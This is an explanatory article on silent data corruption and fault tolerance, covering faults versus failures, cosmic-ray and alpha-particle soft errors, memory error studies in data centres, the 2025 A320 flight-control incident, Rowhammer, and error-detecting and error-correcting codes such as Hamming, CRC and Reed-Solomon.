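# Soft errors, silent corruption and building reliable systems from unreliable parts

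## What can go wrong in a computer without anyone noticing?

Fault tolerance is the branch of computer engineering that deals with keeping a system correct when some of its parts go wrong. Computers need it because they have so many parts that in a large enough installation, some part is always failing. A memory cell loses its charge, a cable breaks, or a programmer types the wrong sign. Usually the problem is obvious because a program crashes or a server stops responding. But sometimes the machine keeps running normally with a wrong value inside it. Engineers call this silent data corruption, and much of fault tolerance consists of ways to detect it.

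In a hypothetical bank transfer, a customer sends 200 dollars. The bank's computer holds the amount as a binary number, a row of bits (zeros and ones) in which each place is worth twice the place to its right. While the number waits in memory, the bit worth 4,096 changes from 0 to 1, and the amount becomes 4,296. The customer has enough money, so the balance check passes. The program takes 4,296 dollars from one account and adds 4,296 to the other, so the books balance too. The mistake is discovered only if one of the two customers reads a statement carefully. The textbook *Principles of Computer System Design* (Saltzer and Kaashoek, 2009) explains that when data carry no protection, a change in one bit may turn one legitimate value into another.

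On a Sunday in July 2008, Amazon's S3, a service that stores files for other companies, failed for hours. In *Root Cause* (2008), a short post on All Things Distributed, Amazon's chief technology officer traced the outage to single-bit corruption of messages between servers. Amazon's longer explanation, quoted by the trade news site Data Center Knowledge, was that one bit had changed in a handful of messages, so that "the message was still intelligible, but the system state information was incorrect." The servers used these messages to share what they knew about the state of the whole system, so the wrong information spread. Amazon protected its customers' files with checksums, short values computed from data and recomputed later to detect changes, but it had no such check on the internal messages. At 10:32 a.m. its engineers decided to stop all communication between the servers, clear the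 system's state and start again. They could not begin to restore request processing until 2:20 p.m. Amazon later added checksums to the messages.

### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures, though everyday English uses the three words for much the same thing. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the definitions that later work treats as standard. A failure occurs when the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of the error. In the bank example, whatever flipped the bit is the fault, the 4,296 in memory is the error, and the wrong payment is the failure.

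A fault doesn't always cause an error, and an error doesn't always cause a failure. Saltzer and Kaashoek give the example of a logic gate whose output is stuck at zero, which does no harm until a calculation needs the gate to produce a one. Likewise, if the bank's program had written a new amount over the 4,296 before using it, the error would have disappeared and nobody would have lost money.

What counts as a failure also depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. The failure of a memory chip is a fault in the computer that contains it, and the failure of the computer is a fault in the bank. In Saltzer and Kaashoek's example, a tyre goes flat, but the driver fits the spare in time to keep an appointment, and the person waiting never learns of the trouble. Engineers call this masking the error. Avižienis and colleagues point out that a system can meet its specification and still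 fail its users because the specification was wrong, so people may disagree about whether it has failed.

### Faults that pass, return or stay

What helps against a fault depends on how long it lasts. *Characterizing the Impact of Intermittent Hardware Faults on Programs* (Rashid, Pattabiraman and Gopalakrishnan, 2014) describes a transient fault as a one-time event that usually lasts a single tick of the processor's clock and is unlikely to recur in the same place. The usual example is a cosmic-ray particle striking a chip. A soft error occurs when a transient fault changes a bit in undamaged hardware.

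A permanent fault is always present. *ITHICA* (2026), a paper on catching the wrong results of defective processors, lists three sources of such faults, which are manufacturing flaws, wear with age, and design mistakes. Manufacturing flaws differ from chip to chip, whereas a design mistake affects most or all of the chips in a batch.

Intermittent faults come and go at the same spot. They have a lasting cause, most often a transistor that is wearing out, but appear only under certain conditions of temperature, voltage or data. Saltzer and Kaashoek recount a case from Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory in the 1970s. The memory chips in the laboratory's Alto workstation ran for months without a reported error, until the laboratory installed a new text editor that filled the screen with lines, buttons and varied type. Memory errors then became frequent. Certain sequences of bit patterns caused errors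 in the chips, and no earlier program had produced enough different patterns to reveal the problem.

Intermittent faults are hard to study and repair because the faulty part often works when an engineer checks it. Rashid and colleagues cite an analysis of error reports from 950,000 Windows computers, in which about 39% of the reported processor errors were intermittent. The reports covered only errors that crashed the operating system, so the figure excludes faults that did damage without causing a crash.

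Writers use "transient" and "intermittent" differently. Avižienis and colleagues call both transient physical faults and hard-to-reproduce design mistakes "intermittent". Meta (2025), in *How Meta keeps its AI hardware reliable*, an account of its data centres, uses "transient" for faults that appear under heavy load or at certain temperatures, which Rashid and colleagues would call intermittent.

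### Parts that stop and parts that carry on

*PHOENIX* (2026), a paper on recovering AI training runs after hardware trouble, distinguishes three outcomes of a flipped bit: no effect on the output, silent corruption, or a visible failure such as a crash. Which one follows depends a good deal on luck. Rashid and colleagues measured how often each occurs by introducing intermittent faults into a simulated processor running standard benchmark programs. Depending on the program, 41% to 63% of the faults led to a crash and 22% to 43% were harmless. About 14% silently corrupted the results. These shares are a guide to the order of magnitude at best, because the experiment simulated only a few programs and left out faults in main memory. A crash wastes time, but it alerts the operator to the problem.

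Meta writes that the industry had reduced soft errors to about one fault per million devices, while silent corruptions in its newer and denser chips occur at about one per thousand. Meta gives no time period for either rate, so the thousandfold gap is more informative than the rates themselves. The gap also suggests that particle strikes cannot be the main source of silent corruption, and Meta points instead to defects in the silicon.

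A part that halts as soon as it goes wrong is fail-stop, and much of computing depends on parts behaving this way. If one server stops, a timer on another machine runs out and a spare takes over, although a very slow server looks the same from outside as a stopped one. A fail-fast part keeps running but reports that its output is doubtful. A part that delivers a wrong answer on time and without warning is harder to handle, because the timer never runs out and the spare stays idle. *Cores that don't count* (Govindaraju, 2021), a paper from Google, observes that most system software relies on the fail-stop assumption without stating it, and reports processor cores in Google's own machines that break it, with a wrong result as the only symptom. *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of faulty chips in AI training, notes that a fail-stop error halts the run, while silent corruption lets it continue from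 a corrupted state. If a faulty part also gives different answers to different recipients, the failure is called Byzantine and has its own theory.

Telehouse, a London building that housed equipment for about 100 telecommunications and financial customers, had a similar mismatch between safeguard and fault in 1997. Its batteries, two diesel generators and automatic switching were designed to act when the outside electricity supply failed. According to Saltzer and Kaashoek, someone inside pulled the wrong switch, and every computer in the building lost power. The backups did not start because the sensors correctly detected that the outside supply was still working.

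### The arithmetic of chains

Rare errors become serious when a job has many steps. Suppose each step succeeds independently with probability p, and the job succeeds only if all n steps do. The job then succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, a job of 100 steps succeeds about 37% of the time.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0.004% |
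| 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% |

You can read the table quickly by multiplying the number of steps by the chance of failure per step. The product is the average number of failures per job. When it is 1, the job succeeds about 37% of the time, and when it is 0.01, about 99%. Saltzer and Kaashoek apply the same formula to the parts of a machine and conclude that, however small the chance of one part failing, a machine with enough parts will be too unreliable to use.

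The formula leaves out repair. If a later step can detect and correct an earlier mistake, the job's chance of success is higher than pⁿ. Fault tolerance aims to make such corrections possible.

### What independence means

Two events are independent if the occurrence of one leaves the probability of the other unchanged. Only then is the chance of both equal to the product of their separate chances. If each step in a chain has a 99% chance of succeeding given that all earlier steps did, the chance that all n steps succeed is exactly 0.99ⁿ, even if the steps are not independent. If the 99% is only an average over all runs, the chance that all 100 steps succeed could be anything from 0 to 99%. It is 99% if all the failures occur in one run out of every hundred, and 0 if every run contains exactly one failure.

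Wrongly assuming that backups fail independently makes a system look safer than it is. Suppose two communication lines are each down for one hour in a thousand. If they fail independently, both are down at once for one hour in a million. Northwest Airlines paid its telephone company extra for a second line to each site served by its flight-dispatching centre in Minnesota. But the telephone company had run both sets of lines through the same conduit, and on 23 March 2000 a contractor boring a tunnel cut through it. The airline cancelled about 125 of its 1,700 flights. Saltzer and Kaashoek, who tell this story, add that in 1986 a contractor cut a single cable and took down seven supposedly separate trunk lines of the ARPAnet, the forerunner of the internet.

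The case for protecting memory with codes also depends on errors being independent. If each bit in a 32-bit word has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, then about one word in 31,000 has exactly one wrong bit, and about one in two billion has exactly two. A code that repairs single wrong bits would therefore correct nearly all the errors. But Saltzer and Kaashoek warn that a power failure could wipe out all the bits at once, and that a mistake in the driving circuitry could corrupt every even-numbered one, so the one-in-two-billion estimate would no longer hold.

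### Three remedies

Engineers protect a system by adding redundancy, which can take the form of extra information, extra copies or repeated work.

Extra information is the form of protection that takes the fewest resources. Seven additional bits are enough to locate and repair any single wrong bit in a group of 56. In the bank example, a checksum computed from the original 200 would not match the corrupted 4,296, so the program could refuse the payment. But a checksum only catches errors that occur after the program computes it, so if a faulty processor had produced 4,296 in the first place, the checksum would have matched.

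Extra copies can protect computation as well as storage. If two machines doing the same work disagree, at least one is wrong, and with three, the majority can outvote a single wrong machine. The extra machines cost money, and identical machines share their design mistakes. Saltzer and Kaashoek mention that some space flight guidance systems use five complete computers, designed by at least two independent vendors.

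Repeating a computation takes extra time instead of extra hardware, and it suits transient faults, which are unlikely to recur in the same place. Against a permanent fault, it may return the same wrong answer every time. Repetition can also cause errors. In Saltzer and Kaashoek's example, an operator who runs the weekly payroll program twice and shreds the extra cheques has probably still filled the database with wrong totals for tax paid.

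All of these remedies can make it hard to tell how well they are working. On MAXC, a Xerox machine, the memory appeared flawless until somebody noticed that the software was ignoring every error the hardware had corrected. On the later Alto 2, a mistake left a quarter of each memory card without error correction or detection, and nobody noticed for about two years.

### Language models and agents

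A language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time, drawing each piece from probabilities learned from a very large body of writing. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, define an agent as a language model plus a "harness", the ordinary software that assembles the model's input, calls tools such as a web browser, keeps track of the task and schedules checks. A language model's mistakes resemble the 4,296 in the bank, because a well-formed value stands where the right one should be. No component has broken, so no hardware alarm sounds, and a false sentence can be as fluent as a true one. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that training and testing reward guessing over admitting uncertainty, so models produce plausible falsehoods when they lack the answer. Such mistakes have become less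 common, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release on an international expert review. In an agent, one mistake can affect every later step. Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of systems made up of several agents. In 72% of the runs, the record already held evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. These errors were silent in a weaker sense than the bank's, since the log contained evidence of them.

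## What flips bits in a healthy chip?

In the bank example, one bit changed while the payment waited in memory. This can happen in a healthy chip. Computers store bits as small amounts of electric charge, and a subatomic particle passing through the chip can disturb enough charge to flip a bit.

### How a particle changes a memory cell

Most of a computer's working memory is DRAM (dynamic random-access memory). Each DRAM cell stores one bit in a capacitor, which is either charged or empty. The charge leaks away, so the chip rereads and rewrites every cell many times a second. Processors contain a faster kind of memory, SRAM (static random-access memory), in which a small loop of transistors holds each bit without rewriting.

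An alpha particle is a fast-moving group of two protons and two neutrons, emitted by heavy elements such as uranium as they decay. As it passes through silicon, it knocks electrons loose, and each electron leaves behind a positively charged gap called a hole. Electrons and holes normally recombine quickly, but a strong electric field around the parts of the cell that store charge pulls them apart first, sending a short pulse of current into the cell. The bit flips if the cell collects at least its critical charge, the smallest amount that changes its state. A smaller pulse has no lasting effect. The flip doesn't damage the silicon, and the cell stores the next value correctly. In DRAM, though, the rewriting cycle preserves the error, because the chip reads the wrong value and writes it back at full strength.

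The charge a particle frees is small but enough to flip a bit. *Terrestrial Radiation Induced Soft Errors in Integrated Circuits*, a lecture by former IBM engineer Rauch, gives a figure of about 44 femtocoulombs for every million electronvolts (MeV) of energy the particle loses in silicon. An alpha particle from polonium-210 starts with 5.3 MeV. If it loses all of that in the chip, it frees about 230 femtocoulombs, or roughly 1.5 million electrons. It also stops within 20 to 50 thousandths of a millimetre, so the charge is concentrated close to the circuits. Beta and gamma rays travel much farther and spread their charge too thinly to matter.

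A neutron has no electric charge, so it cannot free electrons directly. Most neutrons pass through a chip without effect, but occasionally one hits the nucleus of a silicon atom and breaks it up. In Rauch's example, the collision ejects two protons and two neutrons and leaves an unstable magnesium nucleus, which then splits into a neutron, three alpha particles and a carbon nucleus. The charged fragments free electrons just as an alpha particle from outside would.

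These neutrons come from cosmic rays, high-energy particles that mostly originate far outside the solar system. When one hits the upper atmosphere, it sets off a shower of millions or billions of secondary particles, and most of those that cause errors in chips at ground level are neutrons. In New York, about 13 neutrons with more than 10 MeV of energy pass through each square centimetre every hour.

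### How engineers found the cause

In the late 1970s, random errors appeared in a memory chip that Intel had introduced in 1974. Two Intel engineers, May and Woods, introduced the idea of critical charge and explained the errors at a conference in 1978 and in a journal article in 1979. The ceramic lids of the chips' packages contained traces of uranium and thorium, which emitted alpha particles that struck the circuits underneath. According to Rauch, the ceramic supplier's plant in Colorado was using water contaminated by waste from uranium mines upstream. IBM later traced a burst of errors in one of its SRAM chips to a bottle of acid. The acid's supplier blew dust out of its bottles with air from a faulty ioniser that contained polonium.

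Cosmic rays took longer to confirm as a cause. In 1975, engineers at Hughes Aircraft blamed them for upsets in satellites, and in 1979 Ziegler of IBM and Lanford of Yale predicted that they would also disturb memory on the ground. *Field testing for cosmic ray soft errors in semiconductor memories* (O'Gorman, Ross and colleagues, 1996) describes how IBM tested the prediction by running the same chips near sea level in Vermont, under 200 metres of rock in Kansas, and in two Colorado towns.

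The chips in the experiment contained polonium, whose radioactivity halves every 138 days, so the error rate changed by almost a factor of two between two measurements in Vermont under identical conditions. The team therefore split the rate into a decaying part from polonium, a steady part from other sources in the chip, and a part from cosmic rays, which it set to zero underground. With three measurements it could solve for all three parts. In Leadville, Colorado, at 3.1 kilometres, the cosmic-ray part was more than ten times its sea-level value, and it rose in step with the number of neutrons. Shielding of more than 0.8 metres of concrete, plus layers of iron and wood, cut the cosmic-ray errors only by a factor of three.

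Slow neutrons can also cause errors in some chips. They have too little energy to shatter silicon nuclei, but they can split boron-10, a form of boron found in the glass that manufacturers used as an insulating layer. In 2000 Baumann and Smith of Texas Instruments put SRAM chips in a beam of slow neutrons, and chips with this glass had about 1,500 times as many errors as a chip without it. Manufacturers could remove this source of errors by changing the material, but they can't do the same for high-energy neutrons.

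### Failures per billion hours

Engineers state such rates in FIT ("failures in time"), where one FIT is one failure per billion hours of device operation. A device rated at 1,000 FIT has a failure about once in a million hours, or 114 years. Rates add up across devices, so 20,000 of these devices have a combined rate of 20 million FIT, or one failure every 50 hours. Unlike Meta's rates for soft errors and silent corruption, a FIT figure includes a time period, but readers also need to know whether "device" means a chip, a megabit or a whole processor.

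O'Gorman and colleagues at IBM later tested 864 commercial memory chips, which held four megabits each. They ran the chips for 4,671 hours on the second floor of a building near sea level and recorded 24 errors in about 4 million chip-hours, or 5,950 FIT per chip. They then ran the same chips for 5,863 hours in a vault under 20 metres of rock. At the earlier rate they would have expected about 30 errors, but they recorded none. Cosmic rays had therefore caused virtually all of the errors above ground.

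As transistors shrank, soft errors became much rarer in DRAM but more common in SRAM chips. A smaller cell has a lower critical charge, but it also collects less of the charge that a particle frees. Ziegler, in *Trends in Electronic Reliability*, a review from about 2002, found that DRAM's error rate per bit fell by about six orders of magnitude in 15 years. By his estimate, 32 megabytes of mid-1980s chips would have an error about every eight hours, while the same amount of newer memory might go a century without one. SRAM's error rate per bit fell only about tenfold while the number of bits on a chip rose a thousandfold, so its rate per chip rose about a hundredfold. Design also mattered a great deal, since error rates in 16-megabit DRAM chips from different manufacturers differed by more than a factor of 1,000.

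### What happened in real data centres

DRAM errors in Google's servers were more common than they should have been if particles were the main cause. In *DRAM Errors in the Wild* (2009), Schroeder, Pinheiro and Weber analysed two and a half years of records from a large fleet of these ordinary servers, with memory from several vendors. The average module, a plug-in board of memory chips, had 3,751 correctable errors a year. The storage writer Robin Harris, quoted in the blog post *DRAM Error Rates* (2009), said this was hundreds to thousands of times more than people had thought.

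The errors were spread unevenly across modules. Only about 8% of modules had any correctable error in a given year, and a module that had one was far more likely to have another. Particles strike at random, so they would not repeatedly hit the same module. Schroeder and colleagues concluded that lasting faults caused most of the errors, whereas earlier work had suspected passing ones.

Hwang, Stefanovici and Schroeder made the same point in the title of *Cosmic Rays Don't Strike Twice*, their 2012 study of three scientific computing installations and 20,000 Google servers. According to StorageMojo's summary, *DRAM errors soft and hard* (2012), lasting errors were common, but many of the faulty locations were not permanently stuck. They had become error-prone, perhaps only under certain patterns of use, which fits the description of intermittent faults. *Revisiting Memory Errors in Large-Scale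 Production Data Centers*, by Meza, Wu and colleagues, found that most memory errors in Facebook's servers came from the controllers and channels that connect memory to the processor, not from the memory chips.

These studies count errors, and one bad cell can produce thousands of them if a program keeps reading it. They therefore show that particle strikes cause a small share of logged errors, not that strikes are rare. The cause matters for repair because correcting the value is enough after a strike, while a module with a lasting fault needs replacing.

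Graphics processors (GPUs) and other AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked DRAM chips placed beside the processor. *RangeGuard* (2026), a paper on protecting the memory of AI systems, cites a two-year Huawei study of 15,000 accelerators, which averaged 35 memory errors each per month. It also cites Meta's 54-day run to train the language model Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs. Memory errors that the hardware could not correct interrupted that run 72 times, or once every 18 hours on average.

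Converting these figures to FIT shows why nobody should compare them without asking what was counted.

| Measurement | Approximate FIT per device | What counts as an event |
|---|---|---|
| O'Gorman and colleagues, chips near sea level | 5,950 | any soft error in a 4-megabit chip |
| O'Gorman and colleagues, same chips under rock | below 450 | the same |
| Schroeder and colleagues, Google servers | 430 million | a correctable error in a memory module |
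| Huawei accelerators, cited in *RangeGuard* | 48 million | a memory error in an accelerator |
| Llama 3 training run, cited in *RangeGuard* | 3,400 | an uncorrectable memory error that stopped the job |

On this measure, a memory error in a single GPU would stop Meta's run about once in 34 years. Because the run depended on all 16,384 GPUs at once, memory errors stopped it about every 18 hours.

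Memory may not be a GPU's least reliable part. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) studied two and a half years of errors on Delta, a large American research computer. The mean time between errors was more than 30 times longer for GPU memory than for the rest of the GPU hardware. The most vulnerable component was a small control processor on the GPU. These results come from one installation and may not carry over to other machines.

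### The Airbus A320 in autumn 2025

Neutrons are more plentiful at cruising altitude than on the ground, so aircraft computers are more exposed. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 was flying from Cancún to Newark at 35,000 feet in smooth air when it pitched nose-down without any command from the pilots and lost about 100 feet. NTSB Reports (2025), a site that republishes US National Transportation Safety Board records, lists minor injuries to 18 passengers and four flight attendants. The autopilot stayed on, and the crew diverted to Tampa.

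On 28 November Airbus (2025) announced that its analysis of the event showed that "intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls." The suspect part was the Elevator Aileron Computer (ELAC), which helps control the aircraft's pitch and roll. Regulators ordered airlines to replace or modify the affected units before the next flight. About 6,000 aircraft potentially needed the change, which for most meant going back to an earlier version of the software.

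The Sun is an unlikely cause. Keith Ryden and Clive Dyer, in the University of Surrey's *Expert comment* (2025), called Airbus's wording "somewhat puzzling", because radiation at the aircraft's altitude was normal that day. A solar storm briefly raised it to almost ten times normal, but only on 11 November. SIDC, the Belgian space-weather centre, agrees with them and considers a cosmic ray the most plausible source. Its *Single Event Upset* reports that Airbus used a simulator coupled to real aircraft parts to rule out every explanation except a flip caused by radiation. Airbus reached that conclusion by elimination, however, and a flipped bit leaves no damage for investigators to find.

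Later official documents have been more cautious. The safety board's account says that Airbus identified "a concern with ELAC software design" as a possible contributing factor, and does not mention radiation. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which the European regulator issued on 8 July, refers only to a malfunction of the computer as a possible contributing factor. The safety board has not yet published a final cause.

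The older software does nothing to stop particles, so its advantage would be in tolerating the wrong value. In *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, Daniels (2026) describes his work on the Airbus A380's landing gear, where his team kept three copies of each critical value so that the program could detect a corrupted copy and restore it from another. He suspects that the new ELAC software added a function that the other computers did not cross-check, and that it lacked this kind of protection. He presents this as a guess because Airbus has released no details. If he is right, the flip was an ordinary event and the software design allowed it to cause a failure.

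### Flips made on purpose

People can also cause flips deliberately. DRAM cells sit so close together that heavy use of one row can drain charge from the rows beside it. In 2014 Yoongu Kim and colleagues reported in *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* that 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested had this weakness, now called Rowhammer. Rowhammer is a security problem because a program can use it to change data it has no permission to write. In 2025 Chris Lin, Joyce Qu and Gururaj Saileshwar of the University of Toronto demonstrated Rowhammer on the memory of an Nvidia graphics card. A single flip in the stored numbers of an image-recognition model cut its accuracy from about 80% to below 1%.

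A code that repairs single flips works well when errors are rare and independent, because two then almost never fall in the same word. An attacker can cause flips that are neither rare nor independent. Kim and colleagues found words with several flipped bits, more than such a code can repair. A FIT rate measured under normal use also doesn't predict how often an attacker will succeed. For the graphics card, Nvidia advised customers to turn on error correction, which repairs single flips but takes away some speed and memory capacity.

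## How does a code find and repair a flipped bit?

The error correction that Nvidia recommended as a defense against Rowhammer uses an error-correcting code. Like a checksum, such a code adds a few check bits that the machine computes from the data and recomputes later. In a good code, the pattern of mismatches between the stored and recomputed check bits also shows which bit changed. A bit has only two values, so the machine can repair the wrong bit by flipping it.

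### One parity bit

The simplest code adds a parity bit, whose value makes the total number of ones even. The bank's payment of 200 dollars is 11001000 in binary, which has three ones, so its parity bit is 1. If the bit worth 4,096 then flips from 0 to 1, the total rises from four ones to five. The computer can detect the error because the total is odd, and it can refuse the payment.

Parity doesn't show which bit flipped, because any single flip makes the count of 1s odd. Two flips make it even again and go unnoticed. *Error Detecting and Error Correcting Codes* (Hamming, 1950) shows why one parity bit is not enough for a very long word. If the word is so long that it has one error on average, it has exactly two errors about 18% of the time.

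Richard Hamming was a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, which built computers out of electromechanical switches called relays. Two of these machines, with 8,900 relays between them, had two or three relay failures a day. Their circuits detected the failures, but at night and on weekends nobody was there to deal with them, so calculations often stopped. According to a biography from the University of St Andrews, Hamming left a long calculation running one Friday in 1947 and found on Monday that an early error had ended it. He reasoned that if a machine could detect an error, it should also be able to locate it.

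### Distance between words

The Hamming distance between two words of equal length is the number of positions in which they differ. For example, the distance between 0110 and 0011 is 2. A code permits only some of the possible words. These are its codewords, and the smallest distance between any two of them is the code's minimum distance. Each flipped bit adds 1 to a word's distance from the original codeword.

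A parity bit makes any two codewords differ in at least two positions, so a single flip always produces a word outside the code. That word is equally close to several codewords, so the decoder can't determine which one was stored. If any two codewords differ in at least three positions (a minimum distance of 3), a word with one flip differs from the original in one position and from every other codeword in at least two, so the decoder can repair it by choosing the nearest codeword.

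Correcting any t errors requires a minimum distance of at least 2t + 1. If two codewords were only 2t apart, a word halfway between them would be t flips from each, and the decoder could not determine which one the sender sent. Detecting up to s errors without correcting them requires a minimum distance of only s + 1.

A designer can trade correction for detection. Hamming notes that a code with distance 5 can correct two errors, or correct one and detect up to three, or correct none and detect up to four. The designer must choose one of these because a word with three flips may be only two flips from a wrong codeword. A decoder that repairs double errors would change the word to that codeword.

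### Hamming's seven-bit code

Sending every bit three times gives a distance of 3 but adds two check bits for each data bit. Hamming's code achieves the same distance with three check bits for every four data bits. In the resulting seven-bit word, positions 1, 2 and 4 hold the check bits and positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 hold the data.

Every position number is a sum of some of the numbers 1, 2 and 4. Position 5, for instance, is 4 + 1. Check 1 covers the positions whose sum includes a 1, which are 1, 3, 5 and 7. Likewise, check 2 covers positions 2, 3, 6 and 7, and check 4 covers positions 4, 5, 6 and 7. The encoder chooses each check bit so that the positions its check covers contain an even number of ones.

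Hamming's example encodes the number 12, or 1100 in binary. The four bits go into positions 3, 5, 6 and 7. Check 1 covers two data bits that are 1, so position 1 gets a 0. Checks 2 and 4 each cover one such bit, so positions 2 and 4 get a 1. The codeword is 0111100. Suppose the bit in position 5 then flips.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds | check | check | data | check | data | data | data |
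| Written | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Read back | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The decoder now counts the ones again. Positions 1, 3, 5 and 7 contain a single one, so check 1 fails. Positions 2, 3, 6 and 7 contain two ones, so check 2 passes. Positions 4, 5, 6 and 7 contain a single one, so check 4 fails. Adding the numbers of the failed checks gives 1 + 4 = 5, the position of the error. The method also works when a check bit flips, because then only that bit's own check fails.

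Three checks can pass or fail in eight combinations, which is exactly enough for "no error" and seven positions of a flipped bit. In general, k check bits can protect m data bits against single errors if 2ᵏ is at least m + k + 1. Longer words therefore need proportionally fewer check bits. Four check bits are enough for 11 data bits, and six are enough for 57.

Because every combination of failed checks in the seven-bit code points to a position, the decoder always makes a wrong repair, called a miscorrection, when two bits flip. Suppose positions 5 and 6 of the codeword for 12 both flip. Checks 1 and 2 fail and check 4 passes, so the failed checks add up to 3. The decoder flips position 3, which was correct, and produces 0101010, the codeword for 2, which passes all the checks.

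### The code in computer memory

Hamming's remedy was to add an eighth bit that holds the parity of the other seven, which raises the minimum distance to 4. If the overall parity is wrong, the decoder assumes a single error and repairs it. If the overall parity is right but another check fails, at least two bits have flipped, and the decoder reports an error it cannot correct.

Engineers call this SEC-DED, for single-error correction and double-error detection. In server memory, 64 data bits typically have eight check bits, seven to locate an error and one to distinguish single errors from double ones. The memory controller usually computes the check bits on every write and verifies them on every read, according to *Cerberus* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for protecting future memory.

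The code can miscorrect a word with three flipped bits. The eight-bit codeword for 12 is 01111000. If positions 5, 6 and 7 flip, the word becomes 01110110, which has an odd number of ones, so the decoder treats it as a single error. Only check 4 fails, so the decoder flips position 4. The result is 01100110, the codeword for 11. The error log records a successful correction, and the program continues with 11 instead of 12.

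Thunig, Borchert and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Hardware/Software Detection of Multi-Bit Upsets in Memory*, measured how often the decoder for the 72-bit code miscorrects or misses errors of more than two bits. They simulated every combination of three to eight flips, using the Hsiao code, a variant of Hamming's that is common in commercial memory. The decoder miscorrected 56.45% of triple errors and reported the rest as uncorrectable. It detected all but 0.82% of four-bit errors.

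Counting the possible check patterns explains these numbers. In a Hsiao code, one or three flips always make an odd number of checks fail. With eight checks, there are 128 patterns with an odd number of failures, and 72 of them point to a bit position. A triple error should therefore look like a single error about 56% of the time (72/128). An even number of flips produces one of the other 128 patterns. In one of these, no check fails, so about 0.8% of such errors should pass unnoticed.

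Triple errors occur because neighbouring memory cells share circuits. Kim and colleagues cite measurements showing that a single fault in DDR5, the current generation of server memory, could corrupt up to 16 bits in one access. Thunig and colleagues propose that software check the data against a separate checksum after every reported correction, in case the correction was wrong. In simulations with three-bit errors, this removed 98.5% of the silent corruptions caused by miscorrection, but programs ran 29% more instructions.

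### Two codes that interfere

Many memory chips now have a built-in error-correcting code. *HARP* (2021), a paper on finding errors that such codes cannot correct, says that DDR5 chips and the LPDDR4 chips used in phones contain single-error-correcting Hamming codes. The usual version adds eight check bits to 128 data bits, which is enough to correct one error but not to detect every double error.

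The extra code in the chip can make double errors more dangerous. In *COMET*, Alam and Gupta studied chips with this code connected to a controller using SEC-DED. The chip's decoder turned more than 45% of double errors into triple errors, and the controller miscorrected about 55% of those, so up to a quarter of double errors became silent corruption. Without the chip's code, the controller would have detected every double error.

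The chip's code still reduced system failures by more than 35% overall, because single errors are far more common. The danger is greatest when one chip supplies all 64 bits of a word, because all three wrong bits can then reach the controller together. Alam and Gupta design the chip's code so that a wrongly flipped bit always lands in a different word from the two original errors, and the controller never receives all three at once. Their design needs no additional check bits.

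### Detecting errors by division

A receiver that can request the data again only needs to detect errors. Networks usually do this with a cyclic redundancy check (CRC), which treats the message's bits as the coefficients of a polynomial and divides it by a fixed polynomial. The bits 1001, for example, stand for x³ + 1. This is long division without borrowing, so subtracting two bits gives 0 if they are equal and 1 if they differ.

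An example in MIT's *Lecture 15*, a set of slides on data communication, uses 1001 as the divisor. To send 110101, the sender appends three zeros and divides, which leaves a remainder of 011. It replaces the zeros with the remainder and transmits 110101011. The receiver divides the whole string by 1001, gets a remainder of zero and accepts the message.

If the fifth bit flips, the remainder is 010 and the receiver rejects the message. A flip in the second or eighth bit leaves the same remainder, so the receiver cannot tell which bit to repair. If the second and fifth bits both flip, their effects cancel and the error goes undetected. In general, an error goes undetected only when the pattern of flipped bits is divisible by the divisor.

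Practical CRCs use longer divisors. Errors on communication lines tend to come in bursts, and *Internet Protocol Small Computer System Interface (iSCSI) Cyclic Redundancy Check (CRC)/Checksum Considerations* (Sheinwald, Satran and colleagues, 2002) explains how CRCs handle them. A CRC with r check bits detects every burst that spans r bits or fewer. If the bits within a longer burst are random, it misses about one burst in 2ʳ, or one in 4.3 billion with 32 check bits. Ethernet's 32-bit CRC also detects any three flipped bits in a frame of 12,144 bits, the maximum length the paper considers.

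Choosing detection over correction can also make sense in memory. In HBM4, a recent generation of high-bandwidth memory, the controller has only 16 check bits for every 32 bytes of data. According to Kim and colleagues, most systems use these bits for a CRC, which misses about 0.002% of errors, instead of SEC-DED, which misses about 0.4%. With a CRC, the controller can't repair the errors it detects.

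### Surviving a dead chip

A code that repairs single bits is little help when an entire chip fails. *Polynomial Codes Over Certain Finite Fields* (Reed and Solomon, 1960) describes a code that works on symbols, which are groups of several bits. A wrong symbol counts as one error, however many of its bits are wrong.

For example, a sender can encode the numbers 3 and 2 as the line 3 + 2x and transmit its values at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3, which are 3, 5, 7 and 9. Any two correct values determine the line. Suppose the 7 arrives as a 1. The receiver can draw a line through each of the six pairs of points. The three pairs without the wrong value all give 3 + 2x, while the other three give three different lines. The receiver picks the most common line and reads 3 and 2 from its coefficients.

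Reed and Solomon used polynomials with more coefficients and a form of arithmetic in which every result fits into a fixed number of bits. Their example turns three symbols of three bits into eight symbols and can correct any two wrong ones. Any three of the eight symbols determine the message, so there are 56 ways to calculate it. If two symbols are wrong, 20 of these calculations give the correct message and at most four give the same wrong one, so the decoder chooses the most frequent result. Modern decoders use faster algebra, but correcting t wrong symbols still requires 2t additional symbols.

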